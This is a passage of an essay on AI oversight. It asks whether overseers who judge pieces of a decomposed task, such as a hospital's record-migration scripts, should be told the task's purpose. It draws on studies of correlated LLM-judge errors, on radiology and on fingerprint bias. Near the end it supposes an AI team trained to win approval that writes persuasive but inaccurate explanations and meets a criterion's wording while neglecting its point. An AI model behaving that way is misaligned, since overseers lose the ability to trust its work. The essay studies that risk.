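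AI judges share many mistakes even without a false statement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ, the Greek letter phi, is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. A panel of 31 judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.4. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

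*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 in another panel, which meant that ten judges were about as informative as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had reported the same pattern, so better models may not provide opinions that are more independent.

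These panels voted on the same question, whereas the overseers in a tree mostly judge different pieces, so the figures apply most directly where a hospital asks several overseers to check one script. The figures also do not isolate the effect of a common briefing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared instructions, models and training among the causes of correlated errors, but nobody seems to have measured how much a shared statement of purpose adds to the correlation.

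Overseers can make the same mistake without talking to one another. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three AI agents that received the same evidence about an American budget bill. They had to say whether the first such bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. All three saw that the cuts were large enough but wrongly answered no, because nothing in the evidence confirmed that the bill had become law. Since they all agreed, a vote could not correct the error.

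Sharing interim findings can mislead overseers. In *POIROT* (2026), AI auditors tried to identify which component of a system had caused a failure. After reading a summary of one another's suspicions, many kept their own suspect and added the component that others had named most often. Agreement rose in all nine versions of the experiment. In one system, the summary turned about half of the cases from right to wrong and corrected none. A hospital that sends every overseer the purpose should therefore avoid sending a list of current suspicions with it.

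Overseers who aren't told the purpose can also all make the same mistake, because with only local criteria they will all tend to miss faults that depend on the purpose. The hospital could instead have two people write the statement of purpose separately and give each version to half of the overseers. If only one version left out the patients, the overseers with the other version would still have a reason to ask about the allergy fields.

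The hospital could also test the statement before relying on it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. The hospital could add a few scripts with known faults to the overseers' ordinary work, including some faults that matter only to doctors. If nearly everyone who had read one version of the statement missed the same fault, the hospital should suspect the statement before blaming the overseers.

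## What telling every overseer costs, and when it pays

Even a statement of purpose that misleads nobody has drawbacks. Someone has to write it and keep it current, overseers have to read it, more people learn an aim that may be confidential, and the overseers need testing with the statement in front of them. These drawbacks are easier to see in a bigger tree than the hospital's. Suppose a task splits ten ways at each of three levels, giving 1,000 subtasks at the bottom, each with 500 words of work to judge.

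### Reading time

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. The table assumes 240 words a minute and a different person for each subtask.

| What each person reads | Words | Total for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| The piece of work | 500 | 35 hours |
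| A statement of purpose | 150 | 10 hours |
| A full project file | 20,000 | 1,390 hours |

A 150-word statement of the purpose is realistic, since most of the military intent statements that Klein collected had between 76 and 200 words. The project file would take each overseer 83 minutes to read before a two-minute job. Wu and colleagues estimated that reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of their smaller summarising tasks. Sending the file with every piece would undo much of the benefit of splitting the task, because it would multiply the reading by 41.

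Overseers take longer to use the purpose than to read it. If each spends one more minute comparing their piece with the purpose, that adds 17 hours. If 50 of them each spend ten minutes asking someone like the hospital's nurse a question, that adds another eight hours, plus the nurse's time.

The total reading time falls sharply if each person judges many pieces. Twenty people judging 50 pieces each could read the purpose once in a combined 12.5 minutes, and the project file in a combined 28 hours. But they would have to remember what they read, and the experiment with hidden coding defects suggested that a reminder may lose its effect after a single task. Wu and colleagues considered a similar way to reduce reading, having a labeler who had read a book write several summaries of it, but found it difficult to get summaries that were really different.

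### What AI overseers pay

Companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a 10-kilobyte web page at about 2,500 tokens, or four characters per token. If a word averages six characters, including the space, the purpose takes 225 tokens and the project file 30,000. These figures could be too low, because Anthropic warns that its newer models may use up to 35% more tokens than older ones for the same text.

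Repeated text is much cheaper to process than new text. When many requests begin with the same words, the provider can process those words once and reuse the stored result. OpenAI and others call this prompt caching. People can't share their reading this way, so each person has to read the project file from the beginning.

The table uses late-2026 prices from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud. The last column assumes that the first overseer's request stores the file and the other 999 reuse it before it expires.

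| Model | New text, per million tokens | Repeated text, per million tokens | Project file for 1,000 overseers, full price | Same, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $240 | $6.29 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $240 | $12.29 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $90 | $4.59 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $3 | $0.30 |

Telling all 1,000 overseers the 150-word purpose costs $1.80 on Fable 5.2, even at full price. If the overseers were people paid an assumed wage of $40 an hour, it would cost about $420 for them to read the same purpose and $56,000 for them to read the project file.

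According to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*, the discount requires at least 512 tokens of shared text for current Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, so the purpose would have to be part of longer instructions. The shared text must also come first and stay exactly the same, since any change causes a cache miss. The discount is therefore lost if overseers record a first verdict before they learn the purpose, because the purpose then comes after the piece of work, which is different every time. Losing the discount hardly matters for a short purpose, but on Fable 5.2 it would raise the price of the project file from about $6 back to $240.

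The larger expense may come from what a model does after reading the extra information. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents files describing the software project they were working on. The files written by developers averaged 641 words. Adding a file raised the cost of each task by more than 20% on average, mainly because the agents explored, tested and reasoned more. Adding one did not significantly improve the agents' success rate, although developers' files worked better than files written by AI.

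These agents were doing work rather than judging it, and a statement of purpose is partly meant to encourage extra testing. But that testing could easily cost more than the statement itself. Output from Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens, so 300 more tokens of reasoning from each of the 1,000 overseers would cost $12.

Some context saves money. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness on three projects, but it found that giving agents only selected context reduced wasted test runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a concise, project-specific instruction can prevent failed attempts and lower the total cost. Likewise, if knowing the purpose shows overseers which results matter, it might stop them from investigating harmless details.

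### Writing the statement and keeping it current

If 1,000 people will read the statement, writing it carefully is worth a manager's time. A 24-word sentence takes them 100 minutes in total to read, so an hour spent removing two such sentences saves more than three hours of reading. With AI overseers, the money saved is negligible, and the best reason to write carefully is that a mistake reaches every overseer.

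Purposes also change during a project. The hospital might begin the migration expecting doctors to keep access to the old database, then decide halfway through to switch it off. Overseers whose statement of purpose still mentions the old database would underestimate how serious it is to lose the allergy fields.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) shows how much an outdated record can mislead an AI judge. The judges had to say whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They could see the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and in some conditions they also received a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the replaced standards, the researchers had removed the replacement from the record, so the line described the old standard as still in force.

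Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 faults from the documents alone, but only one when it was also given the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the faults that the record had made it miss, but false alarms also returned.

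The record was about facts rather than purposes, so the experiment mainly supports leaving out facts that may change. A hospital that wrote "doctors must be able to treat patients as safely as before" would have nothing to update when it switched off the old database. If the purpose itself changes, some earlier verdicts may no longer be valid. People would need about 23 hours of reading to judge 500 pieces again with a new 150-word statement. The same reading would cost $3.90 on Fable 5.2.

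### Confidential aims

Telling every overseer a confidential aim makes a leak more likely. If each overseer had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the purpose (an invented rate), the chance of at least one leak would be 63% with 1,000 overseers (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 2% with 20. The number of people who know the secret matters more than the length of the statement of purpose.

Using AI overseers avoids the risk of human gossip, but a statement of purpose sent to a hosted model still leaves the company. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, data from Fable models is kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some customers. Google uses content from the free version of its Gemini service, but not the paid version, to improve its products. If the subtasks already contain confidential material, such as a hospital's patient records, the organization has to protect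 that material anyway, and sharing the purpose adds little to the problem.

### Testing the overseers

Overseers who performed well without a statement may perform differently with one, so the hospital should test them with the exact wording they will use. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that replacing a strict standard with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts on one set of cases, depending on the model. Nearly all the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", as the new standard intended, but a test under the strict standard would have predicted few of the changed verdicts.

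Such tests need many examples. To have a good chance of noticing a drop in detection from 90% to 80%, the hospital would need about 200 faulty pieces judged with the statement and another 200 without it. People would spend 16 hours reading them, which is more time than the purpose itself takes, and somebody would also have to prepare the faults. A fixed statement needs only one such test, but if an AI wrote a different statement for each of the 100 tasks just above the lowest level, testing them all this thoroughly would take 100 times as much work.

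### A break-even calculation

For AI overseers, and often for people too, these costs are small compared with the harm of approving a faulty piece. Whether telling pays then depends mostly on how many faults it helps overseers catch and how many it makes them miss. Nobody has measured either number, so this calculation rests on assumptions:

1. The 1,000 pieces contain 20 purpose-dependent faults. Overseers catch 10% of these without the purpose and 60% with it.
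2. The pieces also contain 50 ordinary faults, which a local criterion is enough to reveal. Knowing the purpose lowers the share that overseers catch by 9.8 percentage points.
3. Every missed fault does the same harm.
4. Overseers do not reject more sound work when they know the purpose.

Telling pays if

P × g × H > Q × d × h

where P is the number of purpose-dependent faults, g is the rise in the share caught, and H is the harm each one does if missed. Q, d and h are the number of ordinary faults, the fall in the share caught, and the harm each does.

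Overseers who are told the purpose catch 20 × 0.5 = 10 more purpose-dependent faults and miss 50 × 0.098 = 4.9 more ordinary ones. That is a net gain of 5.1 faults, and it takes about two hours of human reading per fault gained. Telling overseers the purpose increases the total number of faults caught as long as there are fewer than about 102 ordinary faults, since 10 ÷ 0.098 is about 102.

The 9.8-point fall comes from Gupta and colleagues, who told judges about the stakes of a verdict rather than the purpose of a task. It is a proxy for the effect of telling overseers the purpose, which nobody has measured. The study tested three judges with three sentences about stakes on the same set of borderline answers, and the other eight results were smaller falls of between 2.3 and 7.3 points.

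Even less evidence supports the assumed rise from 10% to 60%. Programmers who had a full brief fixed only 39% of hidden defects. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | More purpose-dependent faults caught | More ordinary faults missed | Telling pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10 | 4.9 | 102 ordinary faults |
| Detection rises only to 39% | 5.8 | 4.9 | 59 |
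| Detection rises only to 20% | 2 | 4.9 | 20 |
| Ordinary detection falls by 2.3 points | 10 | 1.15 | 435 |

The benefit is therefore far from certain. If overseers rarely connect the purpose with the subtask they are checking, even a modest loss of attention to ordinary faults outweighs the benefit.

Whether to tell overseers the purpose also depends on the ratio of ordinary faults to purpose-dependent ones. On the original figures, telling them is worthwhile when there are fewer than about five ordinary faults for each purpose-dependent one. The hospital might therefore tell the overseers who check the cleaning of patient records, where information a doctor needs is easily lost, but not those who check whether exported files open correctly.

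Overseers could avoid the loss altogether by recording a first verdict before they learn the purpose, because they would look for ordinary faults without it in mind. This would take human overseers about 45 more hours, 35 to reread the pieces and ten to read the purpose. The same reading costs less than $8 on Fable 5.2.

Wrongful rejections could cancel some of the benefit. If each faulty piece has one fault, 930 of the 1,000 are sound. If the rejection rate for sound pieces rose by five percentage points, there would be about 47 more unnecessary reviews, which would take almost 16 hours at 20 minutes each.

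### When some faults do more harm than others

Faults are rarely equally harmful. If each purpose-dependent fault does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, telling every overseer the purpose is worthwhile until there are about 1,020 ordinary faults. With the original 50 ordinary faults, it stops being worthwhile once each of these does slightly more than twice the harm of a purpose-dependent one.

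At the hospital, harm depends partly on whether anyone notices the fault later. A script that crashes or loses half the records will probably fail a later test, but a record missing its allergy field looks normal until the patient reacts to a drug. If later tests would catch four in five of the 4.9 extra ordinary faults, only about one would reach the doctors. Telling overseers the purpose is most valuable when ordinary faults are easy to notice later and purpose-dependent faults are hard to notice. It is less attractive if an ordinary fault could do irreversible damage immediately, for example by deleting the only copy of the old database.

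### When all the overseers go wrong together

The calculation so far assumes that the statement of purpose is accurate. Suppose instead that it is badly misleading in 5% of projects, perhaps because it says that an outside firm has already tested the scripts. In each of those projects, overseers miss the two purpose-dependent faults they would otherwise have caught. If their detection rate for ordinary faults also falls by 50 percentage points, they miss 25 more of those, for a total of 27 additional missed faults.

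Averaged over many projects, telling overseers the purpose still has a net benefit of about 3.5 faults per project (0.95 × 5.1 − 0.05 × 27). It would do more harm than good if more than about 16% of statements were this misleading.

However, an average ignores the extra harm that faults can do when they arrive together. A hospital can correct a few bad records a month, but 27 extra faults in one weekend might overwhelm the people who fix them. If faults that arrive together do five times as much harm as the same number spread out, the misleading statements do as much harm as 6.75 spread-out faults per project, more than the 4.8 saved by the sound ones.

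Using several different models as overseers might help, and it costs little. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide, each model has its own cache, so the hospital would pay to store the shared text once per model, which is about 30 cents for the project file on Fable 5.2. But different models can still err in the same direction. On the borderline answers that produced the 9.8-point shift, all three of Gupta's judges became more lenient, whichever of the three sentences about stakes they read. Paying a few people to judge a sample of the pieces without seeing the statement would be a more independent check, and 50 pieces would take them less than two hours to read.

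## How far evidence about officers applies to overseers

Much of the case for telling every overseer the purpose comes from armies, but an overseer, unlike an officer, judges work instead of directing it and can usually reach someone higher up. The AI team whose work she checks may be better at winning her approval than at protecting patients, and her fellow overseers may all be copies of one model. Radiologists, clinical trial assessors and fingerprint examiners have jobs closer to hers, because they also judge a piece of something larger. Researchers have tested all three groups with and without context.

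### Acting and judging

When a plan fails, an officer has to come up with a new one. One company commander in Shattuck's exercise saw that he should move, but chose a position he had no time to reach. An overseer can only approve a piece, reject it, hold it or ask about it, so she needs to understand the purpose only well enough to suspect that something is wrong.

An overseer who misunderstands the purpose also usually does less harm than an officer who does. The U.S. Army's current manual quotes regulations from 1941 under which inaction would bring harsher criticism than a mistaken action, but for an overseer, waiting is usually the safe choice. If she holds back a sound script because she has misread the purpose, the migration may finish a day late. In these respects, the case for explaining the purpose is stronger for overseers than for officers.

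But the overseer above has to combine her verdict with other verdicts. Under the Army's manual, it matters more that officers agree on the outcome than on how to reach it, whereas overseers also have to agree on how to judge. This is a reason for overseers to record a verdict on the local criterion before they learn the purpose.

### Being able to ask

In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. The Army's manual presents this as a model of initiative. The paratroopers could not wait for new orders. The U.S. Air Force also expects to fight in conditions that disrupt control from above, which is partly why it adopted mission command.

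An overseer at the hospital can send a message and wait for the answer, so she needs the authority to act on the purpose alone less than an officer does. The hospital therefore has more reason to tell the purpose only to a few people she can consult.

However, she will consult them only if she has a doubt. The overseer who knew only the criterion saw nothing odd about an empty allergy field, so a perfect connection to her manager would not have helped. Asking about everything would not work either. If 1,000 overseers each asked one question that took five minutes to answer, the answers would take 83 hours of somebody's time. Good communication is therefore a reason to let someone higher up make the decision, but a weak reason not to tell the overseer the purpose.

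Some overseers can't ask questions. An AI judge that receives one set of instructions and returns one verdict is like a paratrooper who can't reach his commander, so its instructions have to include everything it needs to know.

### Work made to win approval

Mission command depends on trust. According to the Army, even units that have just met can start with a basic level of trust because they follow the same doctrine.

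An overseer may have no such basis for trusting what she reads. An officer's enemy tries to deceive him but does not normally write the reports he gets from his own side, whereas much of what an overseer reads comes from the system she is checking. If training rewarded that system for getting approvals, its comments and explanations may be persuasive whether or not they are accurate. Of the differences between officers and overseers, this one most supports withholding the purpose, especially when the system could write the statement of purpose or adapt its explanations to it.

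The same pressure also makes a local criterion less reliable. An AI team that knows the criterion can satisfy its wording and neglect everything else, and an overseer who has only the wording must approve the result. If she knew the purpose, she would have grounds to object. The hospital could get some of both benefits by telling its overseers the purpose without showing the AI team their briefing.

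### Shared training and shared errors

Officers spend years learning the same doctrine and vocabulary, which helps them interpret a commander's intent in similar ways. But they are still different people, so when one misreads the intent, another may read it correctly.

Copies of one model will probably interpret a statement of purpose more consistently than officers would, even when they misread it. Mixing models only partly prevents shared mistakes, as the panels of AI judges showed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models shared more errors when they had the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined why more capable models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions did not seem to explain the similarity, and a different architecture might not prevent it.

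Even a different kind of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models" from other vendors and found that their errors were correlated. One vendor had warned that its model might read negations and scope limits too literally. Language models explicitly told to heed negations and scope limits still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors.

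Shared errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons Hossain and colleagues made, one AI system seemed significantly better than another only if they ignored the judges' shared errors.

An army has little reason to keep half its officers ignorant of the aim, because officers already make different mistakes. If a hospital's overseers are all copies of one model, they may make different mistakes only if they know different things, which is a reason to tell only some of them the purpose of the whole task.

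### Radiologists and the referring doctor's question

A radiologist judges one image from a patient's course of treatment. The doctor who orders the image sends a request that may describe the patient's symptoms and ask a question. Researchers can show the same radiologist the same image with and without this information, which is close to the missing experiment on overseers.

*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies that made this comparison for various diagnostic tests. Ten used patients' real information, and six used plausible information that the researchers had invented. Overall, the information made readings more accurate, and it did not make them significantly less accurate in any study. The benefit was smaller with real information, so the invented information may have been more helpful than what doctors actually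 write.

*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and also found a benefit overall. The table shows five of those studies.

| What the request added | Size of study | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about one abnormality in neck scans | 79 scans, 6 readers | 0% of reports described it | 100% |
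| A question about where a feeding tube ended | 188 X-rays | 31% of reports gave the position | 95% |
| The exact place of an injury | 50 X-rays, 7 readers | 72.3% of readings correct | 80.3% |
| A drawing that marked the painful part of the foot | 226 X-rays, 7 readers | 79% of readings correct | 82% |
| A clinical history for a chest X-ray | 247 X-rays, 5 readers | No significant difference | No significant difference |

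The largest gains came from asking a question, but the question may not have helped the radiologists see more. They may have noticed the feeding tube and thought it not worth mentioning. The 31% is also only four reports. Either way, the doctor who needed to know about the tube learned nothing about it from the other reports. The hospital's overseer was in much the same position as the radiologists when she watched the script delete an empty allergy field and had no reason to mention it.

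Clinical information could also mislead. In a study of 50 CT scans, radiologists changed 19 of 100 reports after reading the request. Ten reports became more accurate, but in the five cases where the request was wrong, three reports became less accurate. In another study, which used hard-to-interpret chest X-rays of children, radiologists found significantly more signs of disease in healthy children when the researchers attached a history that suggested illness. The history made no significant difference on X-rays of children who were ill.

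The Health Imaging article *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes a later review. In that review, some studies found that histories helped radiologists, and others found that histories biased them and led to more false alarms.

Timing also mattered, which is a difficulty for the proposal to reveal the purpose late. Nine readers examined 64 X-rays of children three times: with no history, with a history before they looked, and with a history afterwards. Their accuracy scores were 0.675, 0.745 and 0.693. Only the history given first made a significant difference, probably because it told readers where to look, while a history given afterwards could only change how they interpreted what they had already seen. An overseer who learns the purpose after her first verdict should therefore examine the script again, not just reconsider her verdict.

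### When a better score is misleading

*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* warns that simple comparisons can make prior information look helpful even when it makes the reading itself worse. For example, *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* found, in a study of 84 patients, that three readers correctly identified primary tumours 77% of the time without clinical information and 87% with it. But if a history mentioned treatment for a tumour, a radiologist could report the tumour without seeing it any better.

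This matters because the referring doctor knows the history too. Suppose the history alone puts the odds of a tumour at 4 to 1, and the image alone would triple the prior odds. The correct combined odds are 12 to 1. If the radiologist has already included the history in her report, and the doctor treats the report as evidence from the image alone, the doctor will multiply by four a second time and get 48 to 1. *New methods* therefore proposes that researchers measure how accurate the history and the reading are in combination, once when the radiologist has seen the history and once when she has not.

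In a task tree, a colleague's approval can cause the same double counting. If the hospital's overseer approves a script partly because a colleague did, the overseer above her will count the colleague's opinion twice. Telling her that doctors must be able to treat patients safely doesn't cause this problem, because it helps her judge which faults matter but gives no evidence of whether the script has them.

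### Trial assessors who know the treatment

In some clinical trials, the assessor is not told which patients received the new treatment. An assessor who knows may see more improvement in those patients, especially if she hopes the treatment works.

The best-known evidence comes from reviews by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, a Danish researcher, and his colleagues. For their 2012 review in the BMJ, they collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same kind of yes-or-no outcome within a single trial. They compared the results with a ratio of odds ratios:

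ROR = OR (unblinded) / OR (blinded)

An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment to the odds without it, so a lower number means a more effective treatment. The ratio of odds ratios (ROR) is the odds ratio found by unblinded assessors divided by the one found by blinded assessors, so it is 1 if both groups see the same benefit. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports an ROR of 0.64 for subjective outcomes. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would typically have found about 0.51. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.43 to 0.96, and its upper end is close to no difference between the two groups.

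*Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier reviews found exaggeration of 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

Other comparisons found a much smaller effect. *Empirical Evidence* combined four studies that included both objective and subjective outcomes and found an ROR of 1.01, practically no difference. The objective outcomes may have lowered the average effect, because an assessor's hopes can't change whether a patient has died. These studies also compared blinded trials with separate unblinded trials, which may have differed in their patients or in how carefully researchers ran them.

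A larger analysis from 2023, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, included 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Comparisons between trials provided low-certainty evidence that unblinded assessors overstate the benefit of treatment. Three studies that compared assessors within the same trials provided moderate-certainty evidence of the same bias. The bias is therefore probably real where assessors have to use judgement, but its size is uncertain.

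Checking whether a program returns a list in alphabetical order leaves about as little room for an overseer's hopes to affect the verdict as recording whether someone has died. Judging whether new records are safe for patients leaves more room, as does judging whether someone's pain has improved. So the verdicts for which an overseer most needs to know the purpose are also the ones that other information is most likely to bias.

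But blinding does not usually hide the trial's purpose. An assessor can know that a trial is testing a drug for back pain, and even which change in pain would matter to patients, without knowing who took the drug. The hospital could copy this by telling its overseers why it is moving the records, but not which model wrote a script or whether anyone has rejected an earlier version.

### Fingerprint examiners and the rest of the case

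In the first of two experiments, Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague told them that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield. Three experts now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original verdict. The experts had agreed to be tested at some time in the following year but did not know that this was the test.

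Dror and Charlton then tried more ordinary information on six other experts. Each re-examined eight pairs from their own past cases, four with no story and four with one that contradicted their earlier verdict, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

The experts changed four of the 24 verdicts that came with a story (17%) and two of the 24 that came without one. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites the 17% figure as an early demonstration of bias. If the stories had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least four of the six changes were to verdicts that came with a story. One expert also made three of the six changes. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* confirms that examiners sometimes change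 their minds about the same prints without any biasing information, so a changed verdict is not enough to show bias.

Later experiments, by contrast, found no clear effect from case information. Hall and Player showed 70 experts a pair of prints from either a forgery or a murder, and the type of crime made no clear difference to their verdicts, although the experts felt it had affected them. Critics replied that some participants may not have noticed the details of the crime, that they could have talked to each other, and that people who know they are in an experiment may be unusually careful. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) varied how much experts and students knew about a case before comparing prints. Hiding the case information made no difference, and neither did removing only the irrelevant parts.

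Stevenage and Bennett (2017), in *A biased opinion*, trained 48 students to compare fingerprints and gave each 72 pairs, with the result of a DNA test. Half the students had only two seconds to look at each pair. When the task was hard, a misleading DNA result made students less accurate, and a correct one could make them more accurate.

They also describe a larger study in which Langenburg and colleagues asked 43 experts and 86 novices to verify other people's verdicts. Novices were more likely to repeat an error when they knew the original verdict. Experts who knew it became more cautious, giving fewer definite answers and making fewer errors than experts who had not seen it. In a smaller study, six experts checked colleagues' work knowing the original verdicts. They caught all nine false matches but repeated all six missed matches.

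Telling someone how serious a crime was resembles telling an overseer what is at stake. In an experiment by Searston and colleagues, students said "match" more often when the crime was serious, but were no better at telling matching prints from different ones. This adds to the concern that mentioning patients' lives might only make an overseer quicker to reject.

### A question and an answer in one briefing

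Radiologists did best when told what to look for, while fingerprint examiners were most at risk of error when someone hinted at the answer. This contrast comes partly from study design, because researchers mostly gave radiologists true information but often gave fingerprint examiners misleading details. Where researchers in either field tried both, information that suggested an answer tended to help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

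A question such as "Where does the feeding tube end?" is safer because it doesn't suggest an answer, so it can't be wrong in the same way. It can still waste a radiologist's time or draw her attention from something more important, but she has to look at the X-ray to answer it.

Suppose the hospital gives its overseer this briefing:

"Doctors will prescribe from these records, so check whether anything they could learn from an old record is missing from the new one. The team has already tested the script and found nothing missing."

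Like the question about the feeding tube, the first sentence prompts her to go back to the script and check what it deletes, and perhaps then to go to the nurse. The second gives her an answer, as the DNA result did, and she may accept it precisely because the matter is unclear, as it is when she has to decide whether an empty field contains any information. The team could even be telling the truth as it understood it, if it had counted only fields with something in them.

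The hospital can keep the first sentence and delay the second. She would record her verdict on the criterion, read the first sentence, and examine the script again with the question in mind. She would learn what the team had found only after writing down her answer. This takes a few extra minutes, but if the team was wrong, her answer will differ from theirs and give the overseer above her a reason to investigate.

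A more specific question can help an overseer find a particular fault, but it can also narrow what they notice. "Does the script delete empty allergy fields?" would almost certainly expose this fault, and the most specific questions produced the largest gains among radiologists. But when 20 fingerprint examiners counted the details in crime-scene prints, they recorded an average of 12.7 if they saw the print alone and 10.1 if the matching print was beside it. An overseer who looked only for allergies might overlook an empty field for kidney disease, which can also change what a doctor should prescribe.
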